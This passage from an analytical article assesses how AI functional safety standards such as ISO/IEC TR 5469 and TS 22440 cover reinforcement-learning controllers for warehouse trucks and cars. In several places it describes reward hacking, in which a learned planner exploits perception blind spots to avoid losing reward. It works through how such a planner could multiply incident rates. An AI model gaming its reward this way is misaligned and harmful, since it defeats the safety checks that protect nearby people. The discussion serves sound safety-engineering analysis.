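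Neither subclause contains a number or a link to the safety integrity level. In TR 5469, the abbreviation SIL stands for "software in the loop", a kind of simulation test. Clause 9 ties verification planning to the required level of functional safety but leaves the developer to work out how.

Annex C comes closest to a graded scheme. It draws on a quality guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and sorts measures into low, middle and high levels. For test data, the middle level calls in principle for every pair of relevant values. At the high level, engineers set a stricter standard if the risk warrants it, such as every combination of three. The truck's turning tests need nine runs to cover every pair and 27 to cover every triple. But the annex does not match its levels to SILs, so a team with a SIL 2 function cannot tell which one applies.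 Its measures cover data sets and trained models, and none is specific to rewards.

Clause 8 is a self-described "literature review". Its subclause on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters a model's inputs to fool it, cites 19 works, but the paragraphs on reward hacking and exploration cite none. The bibliography has more than 150 entries, but no title mentions reinforcement learning, and it omits the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that established both terms. The guidance therefore gives engineers no source for more detail on either topic.

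The process FMEA in clause 11 covers offline training only. This matches the classification table, which excludes online learning at every level except D. The analysis should include a truck that practises on a real floor before release, but its stated purpose is to eliminate sources of "bias and limitation", so a team could complete it for the trained model without asking whether training might injure a technician. The only specialised method the clause suggests is for perception systems that classify what they detect.

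### The warehouse robot in Annex B

One of the two worked examples in Annex B of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition is a driverless truck that carries materials around a warehouse, which appears to be what the team needs.

In the example, only the protective stop uses machine learning. Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates how far away everything is. Conventional software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if so. The navigation software is in a separate "application domain", which the example assumes is isolated from the safety functions.

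Under that assumption, the analysis leaves out the driving and its effect on how often the protective stop has to act. The annex therefore gives no guidance on how to classify a learned driver, let alone how to check its reward.

The other example is a car with a neural network that interprets camera images. The example names DriveNet as one such network but cites a paper about detecting distracted drivers. Neither example involves reinforcement learning.

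Both examples put their networks at level A1 and in Class II. To justify Class II, a team has to analyse each desired property at every relevant stage of the three-stage principle. Each example marks twelve combinations of property and stage but shows the analysis for only one, which for the warehouse truck is the verifiability of the network's outputs. The criteria there include "pixel level KPIs" (key performance indicators), test plans and "predetermined stopping criteria", but no figure for how many pixels may be wrong. The car example does give a figure for checking labels: two people label each image, and a third relabels a random 10%. This check can't be applied to a reinforcement learner, which has no labels.

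The format would work for a reward. In one row, the team could explain how it knows that a rising reward doesn't hide close passes. The criterion could be the stopping rule from the truck's training, under which the simulator must count less than 10% more close passes than the scanner. Justifying the 10% limit would take much longer than the afternoon needed to write the row.

### Class III components and safer designs

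The classification table in TR 5469 offers no method for a Class III component at levels A1 to C. Clause 10, however, suggests considering test statistics when justifying both Class II and Class III technologies. If statistics could justify a component at those levels, the component would have a known method and would belong in Class II. An assessor would be wise to follow the table and treat the statistics as supporting evidence.

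The table also reflects what was known in January 2024. Most of the methods for safer exploration described earlier appeared in 2025 and 2026, and the document has no procedure for deciding whether such a method moves a network from Class III to Class II.

Clause 5 also leaves out AI used for inherently safe design. Suppose a learned route planner cuts the truck's encounters with people from 100 an hour to ten, and missed detections fall in proportion. A note on level C allows for AI that provides additional risk reduction, as long as its failure isn't critical to the acceptable level of risk. But TR 5469 has no method for crediting the tenfold reduction to the design.

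Leaving it out is probably sensible for now, because a planner rewarded for avoiding the people its sensors detect could exploit the sensors' blind spots, as in the tight turn.

### Does the report describe a learned controller at all?

Ladkin raises a more basic objection, that the description of AI in TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control. In adaptive control, a learned component adjusts a machine's commands while the machine runs.

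Ladkin's counterexamples come from NASA. In July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew flew it towards Sioux City by varying engine thrust. NASA later equipped an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, with a system that turned the pilots' normal control inputs into thrust commands. The MD-11 landed using this system in August 1995. By his account, a neural network converted the inputs and kept learning in flight.

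In the early 2000s, NASA tested a neural network on the NF-15B, a modified fighter. The system was meant to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost control surfaces, for instance in battle, and to perform some manoeuvres better than a pilot could with standard controls. Of the two cases in Ladkin's paper, this one is better documented. The paper reproduces the NF-15B's control diagrams but cites only a NASA project description for the other case, the MD-11.

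Ladkin quotes TR 5469 as describing AI as an algorithm combined with a model. He interprets the model as a store of knowledge, or oracle, that the algorithm queries to produce an output such as a prediction. An adaptive controller instead works in a loop. Sensors update a picture of the aircraft and its surroundings, the controller issues commands, the aircraft responds, and the sensors measure the result. The controller sends no queries, and its outputs are commands rather than predictions. Ladkin calls this difference irreconcilable. He also objects to the quoted text's description of the algorithm as ordinary software that contains little knowledge of the task, whereas an adaptive controller contains the neural network and largely determines whether the aircraft is safe.

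Ladkin does not discuss reinforcement learning, but the objection would also apply to the truck's policy, because it has the same position in its loop as NASA's networks have in theirs.

However, his quotations match a draft from June 2022, which he reprints in an appendix. The wording changed before publication.

| | June 2022 draft | Published edition, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What holds the knowledge of the task | The model | The parameters |
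| What computes an output from it | An algorithm | The model |
| What existing standards can often cover | The algorithm | The implementation of the model |
| Role of that part in safety | The algorithm "does not play a functional safety role" | Engineers have to demonstrate that the model functions correctly |

The new wording resolves much of the objection. For a neural network, the parameters are the weights and the model is the network that uses them, which describes both the NF-15B's network and the truck's policy well enough. Both versions mention prediction only as an example, as Ladkin acknowledges, so a network that issues commands fits either version. He also complained that the document left "model" and "algorithm" undefined. The published edition defines "AI model" but still doesn't define "algorithm".

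His point about the loop still holds. In the published wording, an algorithm generates the parameters during training and the model then uses them, whereas a network that adapts in flight changes its parameters while using them. A note in clause 7 mentions that the feedback loops are missing, but TR 5469 has no second diagram that includes them. Clause 10 does cover moving machines, through barrier functions and back-up controllers. TR 5469 is therefore more useful for limiting a learned controller from outside than for analysing how the controller learns.

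Ladkin proposes instead to judge a model by its precision, accuracy and traceability, and to require an adaptive controller to be accurate on every input within its operating limits. Applying this to the truck requires a defined correct action for every input, which the verification team lacks. He would also like a network to make the same decisions whatever the order of its training data. A reinforcement learner generates its own data, so the closest substitute is to compare several policies trained from different random starting points.

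### What a survey can leave out

TR 5469 can be defended on the grounds that a technical report is supposed to survey a subject, and that its drafters left the requirements to TS 22440. The wording supports this defence. The draft that Ladkin reprints describes clause 8 as "guidance", which the published edition changes to "literature review". According to the introduction, the document's purpose is to help developers by "fostering awareness".

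This is a good reason for leaving out numbers, since experts had not agreed on any, but a poor reason for leaving out the literature. By January 2024, researchers had been working on safe exploration for decades, and Skalse and colleagues had published their formal definition of reward hacking in 2022.

Ladkin also points out that courts and other organisations treat IEC documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done, even when the documents contain no requirements. A lawyer could therefore present the adversarial reward as accepted good practice, although it does not correct the camera in the document's example.

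Carmakers have a similar problem. ISO says in its introduction to PAS 8800 that it is "not possible" to provide detailed requirements, because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument. The document's section on metrics and thresholds comes under supervised learning, as does the safety argument pattern in the ISO draft. The worked example in BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) is an object-detection function. Teams using reinforcement learning have to adapt material that teams with labelled images can follow at each step.

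General AI guidance does not fill the gap. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 23894:2023 and two published checklists do not specifically address reinforcement learning. It proposes a set of questions called SAFE-RL, one of which is whether the system has a way to detect situations outside its training. In one published answer, the respondent begins "I don't have a complete answer for this" and then assumes that some sort of anomaly detection is already on board. Without an acceptance criterion, an assessor can't say whether that answer passes. AMLAS-RL, the method in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, at least specifies the stages at which a team looks for reward hacking.

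### What TS 22440 promises

According to DIN's listing, Part 1 is to set requirements on terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. These could include a definition of each hazard and a method for dealing with it. Acceptance criteria are not listed, although they could appear among the methods.

BSI says Part 2 applies to all types of AI unless the text specifies otherwise, and that it includes details on machine learning. The statement of purpose, which is the same for Part 3, mentions "adaptive learning" as a capability of AI and unpredictable behaviour as a problem. Neither part's BSI page mentions rewards, exploration or reinforcement learning.

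One change from TR 5469 could help with reward hacking. The older scope covers AI that helps design and develop safety functions, and the new scope adds AI that helps verify them. That would include a learned attacker that searches for exploits in the part of the truck's policy that performs a safety function. A team could then expect some guidance on how far to trust a search that finds no exploits.

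The examples in Part 3 could also be more useful than those in Annex B. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3*, they will cover conventional safety functions that protect people from a system that uses AI. A learned driver with a protective stop would be one example. The joint working group writing the series has experts from both the AI and functional safety committees, so it should have the knowledge to include such a case.

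Each hazard would need a different kind of criterion. For exploration, IEC 61508 already provides the numerical limits. A machine can hurt people on the practice floor, and the floor's gate switches and supervisor can have SILs like any other safety function. TS 22440 would mainly need to state that the limits apply during training as well as after release.

A flawed reward is a systematic fault, and nobody can calculate how often a team will write one. A table for rewards, modelled on the graded techniques in IEC 61508-3, might call for a safety measure outside the reward at SIL 1 and add a search with planted loopholes at SIL 2. No study has yet measured how much either technique reduces the number of flawed policies that reach service, so the grades would rest on expert judgement, but they would give developers and assessors the same list to work from.

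### A failure rate for automated driving

China and the United States will jointly lead a standard for AI safety in cars that is supposed to provide numbers. According to the state media report *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, China's standardisation administration has approved the start of the project, and experts from Germany, France and Japan are taking part. The report criticises current international standards in this area for containing only general principles and guidelines.

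Li Bo, the Chinese researcher who described the plans, wants quantitative indicators for every stage from safety analysis and testing to monitoring in service. The standard will also cover levels of AI diagnosis and several kinds of redundancy. It is partly a response to large AI models, whose decisions are hard to interpret and inherently uncertain.

Developers would divide the limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours among a car's AI subsystems. Reward hacking makes that division unreliable. Suppose the perception system gets half of the limit, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ incidents an hour. In tests with a conventional planner, the car passes ten people an hour and perception misses one in 200,000. If every miss causes an incident, the incident rate equals perception's share of the limit. Developers then replace the conventional planner with one that has learned to pass people at angles from which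 perception misses one in 20,000, because it loses less reward on those passes. Incidents rise to 5 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, five times the limit for the whole car, although the perception system is unchanged.

To catch this, developers would have to remeasure every subsystem with the final policy driving, and do so again whenever they retrain the policy. The report contains no such rule, but Li lists the processes for developing models further among the possible causes of failure, which leaves room for rules on training. The limit counts operating hours, so it would not cover a technician hit by a car that is still learning.
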